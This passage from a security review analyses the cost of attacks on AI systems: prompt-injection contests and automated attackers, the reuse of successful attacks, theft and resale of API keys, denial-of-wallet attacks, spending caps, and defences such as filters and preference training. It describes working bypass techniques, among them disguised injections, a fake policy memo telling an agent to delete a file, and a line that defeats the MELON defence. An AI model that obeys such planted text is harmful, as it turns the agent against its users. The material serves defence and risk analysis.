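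**cost per success = average spending per target ÷ share of targets that fall**

An attacker's cost per success has to include the money spent on targets that never fell. Suppose he attacks ten targets and gives up on each after 1,000 attempts. Two fall on the 50th attempt and the other eight hold. If we count only the two successful attacks, each success took 50 attempts. Across all ten targets, he made 8,100 attempts, or 4,050 per success. The failed attempts count because he couldn't know in advance which targets would hold.

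The attacker could have brought the figure down to 250 by stopping after 50 attempts. The same is true in the two-part model of Opus 4.5, where an attacker who tries each target once needs about 21 attempts per success. If he makes up to ten attempts at each target, he needs about 24, and if he makes up to 100, he needs about 72. If all targets were equally vulnerable, he would need about 21 in all three cases. An attacker with plenty of similar targets therefore does better to move on quickly, while one who wants a particular company's files has to keep trying as each attempt becomes less likely to succeed.

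Measurements of attackers' effort come mainly from contests and automated tests. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants sent emails to a simulated assistant, usually to make it send a message with the wording and address the organisers had specified. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past a detector and trigger the email tool with exactly the right inputs. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

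About 24,000 of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the first phase made the assistant send the right message, but the detectors caught seven-eighths of those, so fewer than 1 percent of submissions succeeded. Emails that evaded the detectors were also less effective against the model, which called the email tool for only 4 percent of them, compared with about 19 percent of the emails the detectors caught. This is presumably because injections direct enough to make the model act are also easier to recognise.

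For each team that eventually broke a defence, the researchers counted the submissions before its first success:

| Detector | How it works | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Looks for wording typical of injections | 89 |
| TaskTracker | Looks for signs inside the model that its task has changed | 159 |
| LLM judge | Asks a second language model whether the email contains an injection | 506 |

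These averages leave out teams that failed, and more teams failed against the better detectors. In the most complex email task, which required stealing a figure from another email, 60 percent of teams that tried the text classifier with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini beat it, compared with 32 percent for the judge. Successful teams needed an average of 55 submissions for the classifier and 535 for the judge. If failed teams made as many submissions on average as successful ones, each success took about 92 submissions against the classifier and nearly 1,700 against the judge. This estimate is rough because the submission counts also include teams that attacked a weaker model, but it suggests that the ratio between the judge and the classifier was closer to 18 than to the 10 calculated from successful teams alone.

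The number of submissions needed to succeed also varied widely among teams. For the text classifier, the average was 89 and the standard deviation was 426. The two would be about equal if every submission had the same chance of success, so some teams got through quickly and others took a very long time. The detectors were more effective in combination. In the second phase, no submission beat GPT-4o-mini with every defence running, so the number of submissions needed for a success is unknown rather than infinite.

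Participants in the contest had the advantage of knowing how the defences worked and which stage each submission had reached, and they faced no penalty for failures. However, they could not see the assistant's replies, and most of them wrote their submissions by hand.

Software can do the same work much faster. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It rewrites an injection using ten strategies, such as disguising it as an author's note or a system update. If the defence detects the injection, the attacker makes it subtler, and if the target model does not follow it, the attacker makes it more insistent. For each defence, *PIArena* reports the average number of iterations and the success rate on 200 question-answering tasks. Dividing the first by the second gives the average number of iterations per success.

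| Defence | Average iterations per target | Share of targets that fell | Iterations per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (detector) | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| PISanitizer (removes suspect text) | 1.5 | 93% | 1.6 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 1.9 | 84% | 2.2 |
| SecAlign++ (trained model) | 4.6 | 30% | 15 |

An iteration can include several versions of the injection, so there are more queries than iterations. The attack still took only about eight seconds per target on average. At an assumed price of $2 an hour to rent suitable hardware, eight seconds cost less than half a cent. Even if SecAlign++ took three times as long as the average, a success against it would cost under five cents.

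Adaptation accounted for most of the attack's success. Averaged over the researchers' 13 datasets, a standard attack built from known tricks succeeded against PISanitizer 4 percent of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 86 percent of the time. One detector, Attention Tracker, held the adaptive attack to about 1 percent, but only by blocking so much ordinary text that the system's score on its intended tasks fell from 74 to 15 percent.

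Attacks took a few iterations in PIArena but hundreds of submissions in LLMail-Inject, partly because their goals differed. The PIArena attacks only had to change the model's answer, for example by adding an advertisement or a false error message, which is easier than getting an exact tool call past a detector, as LLMail-Inject required. The main PIArena tests also used a small target model. Five cents is therefore a minimum cost for attacking weakly defended systems, not the typical cost of hijacking a well-protected agent.

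A defence can raise the cost per success without raising the cost per attempt. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resist multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user spreads a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages. The attacks' average success rate fell from 74.9 to 14.5 percent. If attackers still spent the same amount on each target, each success would cost them about five times as much.

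### One discovery, many victims

These costs are for finding an attack that works. Once an attacker has found one, he can send the same text to other people. If the discovery costs D, each further delivery costs c and the attack works on a share q of V victims, then:

**cost per success = D/(qV) + c/q**

Suppose discovery costs $500, each delivery costs $0.0001 and the attack works on one victim in five (q = 0.2). With ten potential victims (V = 10), each success costs $250. With 10,000 it costs 25 cents, and with a million it costs a third of a cent. A better detector that made discovery six times as expensive would raise the cost per success to $1,500 for an attacker with ten potential victims, but to less than two cents for one with a million. Against mass attacks, it helps more to reduce q, so that an attack that works on one system fails on others, or to reduce V by fixing the weakness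 before the attacker has reached many people.

Attacks transfer between systems. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest, unchanged, on models the participants had never faced. The attacks triggered the forbidden tool call in 58 percent of cases on GPT-4o, 47 percent on GPT-5 mini and 23 percent on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on the stronger GPT-5.2. Ten in 500 is a low rate, but GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks without new human ideas or feedback from the target.

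People copy attacks as well. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game about breaking into virtual bank accounts guarded by language models. Players wrote instructions telling a model to guard their own account and tried to get the models guarding other accounts to grant access. Each player could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked. The study covers 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

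When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10 percent of the time. Players used only 0.03 percent of the attacks that were circulating among similar players at the same time but had never reached them, which suggests that they were not simply picking up popular texts. They reused failed attacks less than 1 percent of the time, and near-misses, where the model seemed to grant access but the game recorded a failure, about 1 percent of the time. Of the successful hijacks in the analysis, 23.2 percent used a text that the attacker had first received as a victim.

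When victims returned to the game within a week of a break-in, they also changed their defence in 78 percent of cases. The success rate of similar attacks then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to attacks on other players. But 81 percent of the reuse in the two weeks after a successful attack happened on the first day, so a victim who waited a week to warn others would have been too late for most of it.

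Tensor Trust rewarded players for attacking, and the models were much weaker than current ones. Most real victims of prompt injection don't want to attack anyone, and even in the game, reuse came mainly from players who were already attacking. The 10 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary companies. The finding that people copy what they have seen work is more likely to apply to criminals, who can read published research and incident reports, as the attacker in the Cline case may have done.

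Reuse also makes losses vary more. An attacker might send one text, with a one in 1,000 chance of working, to 10,000 assistants that run on the same model with the same settings. If the assistants' weaknesses were unrelated, he would hijack about ten. If they all react alike, he will usually hijack none, but one time in 1,000 he will hijack all 10,000. The average is ten in both cases, so the expected-loss formula gives the same result, but a provider that could easily absorb ten hijackings a year might not survive 10,000 in a day.

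### Rate limits and account bans

Defenders can also make each attempt more expensive without making the model harder to fool. Suppose an attempt costs $0.001, a provider bans an attacker's account after 20 attempts on average, and a replacement account costs $2. The bans add $0.10 to the cost of each attempt, raising it to about a hundred times the original. If a success earns $50, the attacker now needs about one in 500 attempts to succeed to break even, up from one in 50,000.

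For an attacker who wants one particular target, detection may end the attack altogether. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defender notices each failed attempt with probability d and shuts the attacker out, then:

**chance of success before detection = p / (p + (1 − p)d)**

If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and p is 0.2 percent, the rate for one attempt on Opus 5 in the fixed test, an attacker whom nobody notices would eventually succeed. If the defender notices one failed attempt in 100, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 17 percent. If the defender notices one in 20, it falls to 4 percent. A monitor that misses 95 percent of failed attempts can therefore still stop most persistent attackers, if somebody acts on its alerts.

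*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) proposes building the risk of detection into the published scores for jailbreaks. Its measure reduces the credit for each success by up to a fifth, depending on how many calls the attacker made to the target model. One attack method that used all 20 of its permitted rounds drops from 60 to 48 percent on one model. Reporting the number of calls is useful, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary and probably too small for a monitored system. If the defender notices one call in 100, an attacker who needs 250 calls goes unnoticed only 8 percent of the time, so a realistic penalty would be over 90 percent.

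A rate limit slows an attacker but may not stop him. If each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of success, he needs about 350 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Without a limit, a program can make those attempts in minutes. A limit of ten a day stretches them over five weeks, which gives the defender time to notice the failures or change the system. The limit has to apply to something the attacker cannot replace cheaply. If it applies to accounts and he has 100 of them, he needs only a few hours.

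Neither measure works against every attacker. Someone who plants text on a web page needs no account with the AI provider, because the attempts come from the accounts of innocent users whose agents visit the page. Someone preparing an attack on an open model can practise on their own hardware, where no provider can count the failures, and send the victim only the version that worked. An attacker who practises on a commercial model through a stolen API key pays for neither the usage nor a replacement account, since any ban applies to the key's owner.

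## Stolen API keys and forced usage: the bill and how to cap it

In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig discovered that thieves were using stolen credentials to run large language models (LLMs), a practice it named LLMjacking (*The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, 2024). The victim's loss is mostly a bill, so it is easier to limit than the damage from a hijacked agent. A provider can refuse further requests once an account has spent a fixed sum, but some accounts have no such limit and others have one far above their normal spending.

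### From a leaked key to a paying customer

Many keys leak when programmers accidentally publish them in code on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, found 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. AI services accounted for 1,275,105 of them, up 81 percent. That count includes keys for databases and search tools that developers connect to models, and many leaked keys don't work. In one kind of configuration file, used to connect models to outside tools, GitGuardian found 24,008 different passwords and keys, of which 2,117 worked.

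Cyble's *When AI Secrets Go Public* (2026) reports that about 3,000 live websites exposed ChatGPT API keys, some of them in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Thieves also steal keys with phishing emails, malware on developers' computers and, more recently, malicious software packages that infect whatever the developer publishes next. GitGuardian counted 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines in data from one malicious-package campaign, Shai-Hulud 2.

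Some victims had published their keys on purpose. Google used the same type of key to identify websites that display its maps, where revealing the key is harmless, and to authorise paid use of its Gemini models. If someone switched on Gemini in an old maps project, anyone could then use the project's published key to buy Gemini usage, and the key's owner got no warning of the change. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) counts nearly 3,000 public keys that had gained access to Gemini.

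A thief then has to find out what a key is worth. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes scripts that test large batches of keys and record whether each one works, which models it can use and what quota it has. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports an experiment with deliberately exposed keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in which one attempt came less than ten minutes after exposure. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) found that attackers tested most of the AWS keys they collected from decoy AI systems in under 90 seconds. Testing a key costs its owner almost nothing, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which criminals used exposed credentials in a resale service within minutes.

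Resellers usually sell access through a proxy, a server that attaches a stolen key to the customer's request, forwards it to the AI provider and returns the answer. The proxy holds many keys and can switch to another when one stops working, so a victim who revokes a key barely interrupts the business. Sysdig had found more than 20 of these proxies by February 2025. They ran modified copies of a free program called OAI Reverse Proxy, and one developer added DeepSeek-R1 to his copy the day after the model was released.

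By 2026 the trade had become more like ordinary retail. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", services that sell access to many models through one account and advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Customers buy credits anonymously, and free software handles the billing and key rotation. One advertisement offered Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan, or about $5. Unit 42 points out that an operator can't make money by buying usage at full price and reselling it at a discount, though it doesn't claim that every transfer station uses stolen keys. Operators can also read customers' conversations or secretly give them a weaker model.

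The customers seem to have changed as well. In 2024, Sysdig found that about 95 percent of the prompts it collected were role-playing conversations, mostly sexual. Other users, including a student in Russia working on a university project, wanted access they couldn't legally buy. This sample may underrepresent professionals because Sysdig could read prompts only where the attacker had left logging on. Unit 42 describes the typical customer as a developer looking for cheap access, but also warns that foreign states could use transfer stations to train their own models.

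### Microsoft's lawsuit against resellers

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that they belonged to a group the company calls Storm-2139. Some members wrote tools for abusing AI services, others adapted and sold the tools, and the buyers used them to make banned images, including sexual images of celebrities. The group got into the AI services' customer accounts with credentials it had collected from public sources.

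The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft then watched members speculate about who the defendants were and blame one another. Some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities.

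Microsoft considers this a powerful deterrent, but its evidence is how one group reacted. Sysdig was still finding busy proxies in the month Microsoft named the defendants, and Unit 42 reports a growing number of cases in 2026, though both companies sell protection against key theft and have a reason to emphasise the growth in such theft. A lawsuit also takes months, so it can do little for a victim who is losing thousands of dollars an hour.

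### Spending rate, time and the hard cap

The owner of a stolen key keeps losing money until somebody revokes the key or the account reaches a hard cap, a limit at which the provider stops serving requests:

**loss = spending rate × time until the key is revoked, up to the hard cap**

Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a thief using Claude 2 could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, and two or three times as much with a newer model. At $46,080 a day, an owner who discovers the theft after two days would owe $92,160. An enforced cap of $500 a day would limit the loss over the same period to $1,000.

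Actual thefts have reached similar rates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, a small software company that usually spent $180 a month on Gemini was billed $82,314.44 after 48 hours of unauthorised use, or about $1,715 an hour. Unit 42 describes cases in which charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped the thief.

Caps don't take effect immediately, because the provider has to add up an account's usage before it can tell that the limit has been reached. Google says the delay for its Gemini caps can be up to about ten minutes. A thief spending $1,920 an hour could spend another $320 in that time. With that overrun on each day, the two days in the example could cost $1,640 instead of $1,000.

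The period a cap covers also matters. A cap of $15,000 a month allows the same total spending as $500 a day, but a thief could use it up in less than eight hours. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer monthly caps. A company that wants a daily one can run a gateway, a server of its own that holds the provider's key and issues separate keys to staff and programs. If one of those keys leaks, the gateway can refuse its requests once it has spent $500 that day. A thief who steals the provider's key from the gateway can still bypass the daily limit.

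An alert can lead the owner to revoke the key sooner, but it doesn't cap the loss, because the thief can keep spending until someone reads it and acts, however long that takes. If an alert arrives at midnight and the owner sees it at eight in the morning, the thief has spent another $15,360. The figures behind an alert may also be out of date. Google's cost graphs for Gemini can take up to 24 hours to update, so an owner who relies on them could miss $46,080 of spending.

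### Why the bill exceeds the thief's income

Sysdig captured the usage statistics of one proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. In just over four and a half days, its customers sent 132,651 prompts and used 2.2 billion tokens. The proxy's software calculated the cost as $21,868, but it priced every token as input, which is cheaper than output. Sysdig used the average of the input and output prices and estimated the cost at almost $50,000.

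The lower estimate is probably closer to the truth. Each prompt used about 16,700 tokens on average, far more than a typical reply, so most of the tokens were probably earlier conversation that the model had to process again. Over 30 days, the two estimates come to about $143,000 and $325,000. The operator would have needed between 4,800 and 10,800 subscribers to collect as much as the victims owed. According to the statistics, 18 people were using the proxy at the time. With 500 subscribers, he would have earned $15,000 a month, roughly 5 to 10 percent of the bill.

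Some proxies may be larger. An informant told Microsoft's lawyers about one with more than 3,500 users, who would together pay $105,000 a month at the same price. But a flat fee encourages customers to use far more than they would buy at the list price, so the victim's bill also grows with the number of customers. The operator can still profit because he only has to cover his own small costs, so a victim's $82,000 bill is poor evidence that anyone made that much.

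### Running up a bill without a key

An attacker can also spend a company's money through its public chatbot. The attacker doesn't need the company's API key, because every question a visitor asks adds to the company's bill. These attacks are called denial-of-wallet attacks, after denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website until it stops working.

Long conversations are especially expensive. A model doesn't remember earlier requests, so chatbot software usually sends the whole conversation again with each new message. If every exchange adds t tokens, the model processes t tokens in the first exchange, 2t in the second and nt in the nth. For a conversation of n exchanges, the total is:

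**tokens processed = t × n(n + 1)/2**

Suppose each exchange adds 1,000 tokens and the provider charges $3 per million. A hundred visitors who each ask one question use 100,000 tokens, which cost 30 cents. One visitor who sends 100 messages in a single conversation uses 5.05 million tokens, which cost about $15, because the model processes all the earlier exchanges again with each message. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the real difference may be smaller. If the company ends every conversation after 20 exchanges, the same 100 messages cost about $3.

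A single message to an agent can cost much more because the agent takes many steps and usually rereads its accumulated context at each one. With an average context of 50,000 tokens, 200 steps use ten million tokens, or $30 at the same price. A planted instruction to keep checking a page for changes could keep an agent running this long, as could a tool that always returns an error, prompting the agent to retry. The never-ending web page that Google found in its search for injections was a similar, simple trap.

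The attacker may be a vandal or a business rival who gains only from the company's loss, or he may want free access to a model and write a program that sends his own questions through the chatbot. Revoking the key would stop either attacker, but it would also stop the chatbot. The company instead has to limit what each user can spend, for example by restricting message and conversation length, the number of steps an agent may take, and the total cost per user per day. With a limit of 50 cents per user per day, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to cost the company $500 a day. If visitors don't have to log in, he may be able to pass for 1,000 people cheaply, so the company also needs a cap on the chatbot's total spending.

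### Comparing the defences against a stolen key

The table applies several defences to the theft at $1,920 an hour, which the owner would otherwise discover after 48 hours.

| Defence | What it limits | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $92,160 |
| New key every 90 days | Time, but rarely soon enough | Usually $92,160 |
| Quota at a tenth of the thief's rate | Spending rate | $9,216 |
| Credential that expires after an hour | Time | $1,920 |
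| Hard cap of $500 a day | Total | $1,000, plus any delay |
| Automatic revocation after ten minutes | Time | $320 |

Automatic revocation gives the lowest loss here, but it depends on somebody finding the leak. According to Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices*, GitHub scans public code for Claude keys and notifies Anthropic when it finds one, and Anthropic then deactivates the key and emails its owner. A thief's program may still find the key before GitHub does. Scanning public code also misses keys that leak elsewhere, and GitGuardian reports that about 28 percent of the incidents it studied began entirely outside code repositories, in places such as Slack.

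Finding a leaked key doesn't limit the damage unless the owner revokes it. GitGuardian tested leaked credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that a key belonging to an xAI employee stayed on GitHub for two months. The key gave access to private models that appeared to be made for internal data from Elon Musk's companies, so the possible damage went beyond usage charges.

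Anthropic recommends replacing keys regularly, for example every 90 days. This stops keys that leaked long ago from working, but it does little against a thief who starts spending at once. A key stolen at a random point in the cycle has 45 days left on average, and at $1,920 an hour a thief could spend over $2 million in that time. Credentials that last an hour give much better protection against a thief who has only copied one, but a thief who controls the machine that requests them can keep getting more.

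Narrower permissions reduce what a thief can do with a working key. A company can restrict a key to one service, or to requests from its own network, which would make the key useless to a transfer station. Google is replacing its old keys with a type that by default works only with Gemini. Truffle Security reports that Gemini began rejecting old unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026 and that Google planned to reject all old keys by September. A company that uses a separate key for each purpose can revoke one without stopping everything else. Keeping keys where a hijacked agent can't read them removes another way to steal them.

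These limits work only if the thief can't change them. Sysdig observed attackers using stolen AWS credentials to turn on models the victim had never enabled and to turn off prompt logging. Unit 42 warns that thieves who take over a developer's account can create new keys, remove billing limits and disable usage alerts. A program that only queries a model should therefore have a credential that can't change billing or settings, and the accounts that can change them need stronger protection.

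### What providers enforce by default

The main providers now automatically limit many customers' spending, but the limits rise with the customer's payment history. The figures below come from Google's *Billing* guide for the Gemini API and Anthropic's *Rate limits* page for Claude.

| Provider and tier | Default monthly cap | Time to reach it at $1,920 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Tier 1 | $250 | 8 minutes |
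| Google, Tier 2 | $2,000 | About 1 hour |
| Google, Tier 3 | $20,000 to $100,000 | 10 to 52 hours |
| Anthropic, Start | $500 | 16 minutes |
| Anthropic, Build | $1,000 | 31 minutes |
| Anthropic, Scale | $200,000 | More than 4 days |

Anthropic sets no monthly cap for customers on its Custom tier, and Google's caps don't cover customers who pay by invoice. Customers on either provider's standard tiers can choose a cap lower than the provider's.

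The default cap can be far too high for a small customer. Google moves an account to Tier 3 once it has paid $1,000 in total and 30 days have passed since its first payment. The software company with the $82,314 bill normally spent $180 a month, so it would have qualified within six months. Its default cap would then have been at least $20,000, more than 110 times its normal monthly spending, and the thief was spending fast enough to reach $20,000 in under 12 hours. With a $500 cap of its own, the company would probably have kept the bill below $800, even if the cap took ten minutes to take effect.

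Google now also asks most new Gemini customers to pay in advance. Once the balance reaches zero, all the account's keys stop working, so a thief can spend little more than the owner has deposited. The owner loses that protection if they let Google charge a card automatically when the balance runs low, unless they also set a monthly limit on those charges. For the wider Google Cloud platform, *Manage spend cap budgets* describes an optional cap on one service in one project. If the owner lifts the cap after it triggers, it won't trigger again that month unless they set a higher amount.

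OpenAI gives each organisation a monthly usage limit, which usually rises as the customer spends more. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, customers can set a lower limit, but it only sends alerts unless they also turn on enforcement. The spending caps that OpenAI introduced for individual projects in May 2024 rejected requests above the limit, and Willison (2024) welcomed them because he could publish a demo "without risk of accidental bankruptcy". A user later reported in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that the caps had become notifications and that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the change. A customer who set a cap in 2024 and never checked it again may have lost the protection without knowing.

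Anthropic also limits how quickly usage can grow. In any minute, an organisation can exceed its highest recent usage per minute by only a fixed amount. On an account that usually has little usage, this slows a thief at first, but the limit rises with the thief's usage until it reaches the account's ordinary rate limit.

### Who pays the fraudulent bill

The owner of a stolen API key normally has to pay for the thief's usage. Anthropic compares an API key to a credit card number and warns that anyone who obtains one can run up charges on the owner's account. But in the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for fraudulent credit card charges, so card companies have a strong reason to catch fraud. An AI provider that can bill the victim has less reason to, although it still risks losing customers and may never collect from a company that the bill bankrupts.

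Unit 42 finds that victims have very little chance of recovering the money. According to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), the small Mexican development company with the $82,314 bill had asked Google for relief but received no reduction by early March. Truffle Security heard from a Canadian small business with a $10,000 bill and from a developer who said an attacker had run up $1 million. These are victims' own accounts, and people whose bills the provider cancelled have less reason to complain in public, so refunds may be more common than the published cases suggest.

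Google's old keys make responsibility harder to assign. In a forum post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a member of a Brazilian family that owns a tyre shop disputes a bill of about $14,000. He traced nearly all of the roughly 594,000 calls to a maps key from 2021, which had gained access to Gemini when someone enabled the service in December 2025. Google charged the family nine days before it began rejecting such keys. If his account is right, the family had followed the normal practice for maps keys, and the weakness was in Google's design. Charging the owner is easier to defend when the owner has published a key that was always supposed to be secret.

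Customers who set a spending cap still pay for usage during any delay in enforcing it. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says users are responsible for charges during the roughly ten minutes before a cap takes effect. Revoking a key may not stop charges immediately either. PPC Land mentions a developer whose bill grew by $200 in the 20 minutes after he deleted all his keys, though some of that may have been earlier usage that Google had not yet counted.

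### What a cap costs

A spending cap applies to a sudden rush of customers as well as to a thief, so if a company's product becomes popular overnight, the provider stops serving it just when demand is highest. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt a live service. When a Google account reaches its tier's limit, Google pauses Gemini for every project on the account until the start of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit.

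Caps can also trigger too early. In a forum post titled *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer reported that Google had rejected his requests for 15 hours although his account showed only ¥9,089 in spending. Google Cloud's optional caps generally count usage at list prices, so a customer with a 20 percent discount who sets a $1,000 cap loses service after spending about $800. Service can take up to an hour to recover after the customer lifts the cap.

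A company setting a spending cap has to weigh the cost of interrupted service against the cost of a larger theft. Suppose it normally spends $3,000 a month and estimates a 2 percent chance each year that someone will steal its key and spend up to the cap. Raising the cap from $6,000 to $20,000 adds $14,000 to the possible loss, or $280 a year on average. If the lower cap would also interrupt service during a surge in real demand once every five years, losing $5,000 in sales each time, it would cost an average of $1,000 a year. The higher cap is then the better choice if the company could survive a $20,000 bill. For a project that only runs experiments, an interruption costs almost nothing, so a cap just above normal spending makes sense.

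An attacker can also exhaust a cap to take a service offline. At the prices in the earlier example, about 33 conversations of 100 messages each would use up a chatbot's $500 daily cap. If the cap were monthly, one burst could shut down the chatbot for weeks unless the company raised the cap and paid for more of the attack. Limits on each user make this harder, because an attacker runs out of his own allowance before he can use up everyone else's. Separate caps for each project also help. If a company's test project has no cap of its own, someone who steals its key can use up the limit for the whole account and shut down the product that customers pay for.

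## What it costs to block attacks, and how well it works

A defender can make an injection less likely to work by filtering text before the model reads it, training the model to ignore instructions in data, or repeatedly attacking the system and fixing whatever fails. Filtering adds a cost for every document, while training is mostly a fixed cost that a developer can spread over all the model's users. Any of these methods can also prevent an agent from doing some useful work or slow it down.

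### Filters and false alarms

An input classifier scores each document for signs of an injection before the agent reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the surrounding software withholds the document or stops the task. Many classifiers are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks, and a company can add one without changing its main model.

The computing needed to screen documents for attacks is cheap. Screening a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100 with a small classifier, assuming a price of $0.10 per million tokens, and $3,000 with a large model at an assumed $3 per million. Delay may matter more, because the agent has to wait for each check. If each check takes a fifth of a second, an agent that reads 50 documents one after another finishes ten seconds later.

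False alarms usually cost more than either. Suppose ten of the million documents contain attacks, and the filter catches nine of them but also flags 0.5 percent of the harmless documents. It would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 560 would be real. The 0.5 percent is an assumption, but ten attacks in a million documents is realistic, since Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in a million.

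If an employee paid $50 an hour spends two minutes on each alarm, the review takes 167 hours and costs about $8,350, or $930 for each attack caught. Most of those attacks would have failed anyway. If one attack in 1,000 gets past the model on its own, catching nine attacks prevents an average of 0.009 successes, at a cost of about $930,000 per success prevented. Withholding flagged documents automatically avoids the review, but the agent then works without 5,000 documents it should have read.

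Half the alarms would be real only if the filter flagged about one harmless document in 111,000. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. A company can instead send flagged documents to a slower, more accurate second check. If that check clears 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps all nine attacks, about one remaining alarm in seven is real. The second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the filter. For example, both might flag articles about prompt injection, which also produced many of the matches in Google's search of the web.

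A filter with a low false-alarm rate per document can still disrupt many tasks. An agent that reads 50 harmless documents, each with a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 22 percent chance of at least one false alarm. *SecPO*, by Chen and colleagues, reports how filters affected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, calendars, travel bookings and bank accounts. The model completed 72 of 97 ordinary tasks without a filter, but only 57 with Google's Model Armor, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 90 percent of the time with that filter. With Meta's PromptGuard, the model completed 70 tasks, and attacks succeeded 94 percent of the time.

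Some attacks contain almost nothing a filter can detect. One that got past a commercial detector was a note claiming that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to catch that note would also flag many real office memos. Geng and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the attacker's goal matches the user's task. If the user wants an answer from a document, the attacker can plant a false answer in it without including any instruction.

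### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Published tests often make filters look much better than this. VentureBeat reports that PromptGuard 2 and a second Meta safeguard together cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6 to 1.75 percent. But AgentDojo comes with a fixed list of attacks, and a real attacker can rewrite one that fails.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it chose whichever of four methods seemed likeliest to work on each defence:

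- Gradient attacks use a model's internal calculations to find changes in wording that help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts.
- Search keeps a pool of promising injections and has another model rewrite them, using feedback from the target.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
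|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO (for jailbreaks) | Adds protective wording to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks) | Trains the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the input | Above 90% |
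| PIGuard | Filters the input | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching cost almost nothing because they only add a few words to the prompt, and fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time. MELON is more expensive because it runs the model a second time, which can nearly double the computing cost. In the second run, the model only has to summarise what its tools returned. If it makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text. Attackers beat MELON by adding a line telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the instructions.

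Nasr and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed. They also gave the attackers large computing budgets and gave the search each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker may never see. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost to break. For an attacker who wants money, the cost matters as much. A defence that can be broken still works against him if he has to spend $500 to steal $50.

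On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. Testing a defence only with automated attacks can therefore overstate its strength.

Filters may still stop low-effort attacks. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were copies of a few dozen templates, which a filter trained on known attacks should often recognise. But current models already resist most of these injections, so the filter prevents fewer losses than one would expect from its detection rate.

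### How SecPO trains a model to ignore planted instructions

Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions planted in its data, with no extra check on each document. Meta-SecAlign and SecPO both create training examples by taking an ordinary request with some data and planting an instruction in the data. Each example has a good answer, which responds to the user, and a bad answer, which follows the planted instruction. Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

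Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method. DPO compares the model with a reference copy from before training, so that the model doesn't drift too far and lose its other abilities. But the reference copy receives the same planted instruction and often follows it, so the comparison holds the model close to the behaviour that training is meant to remove.

Chen and colleagues changed what the reference copy reads. In SecPO, short for secure preference optimisation, it receives the data without the planted instruction, so its preferences show how a model that ignored the attack would behave. Let P be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ the probability from the reference copy:

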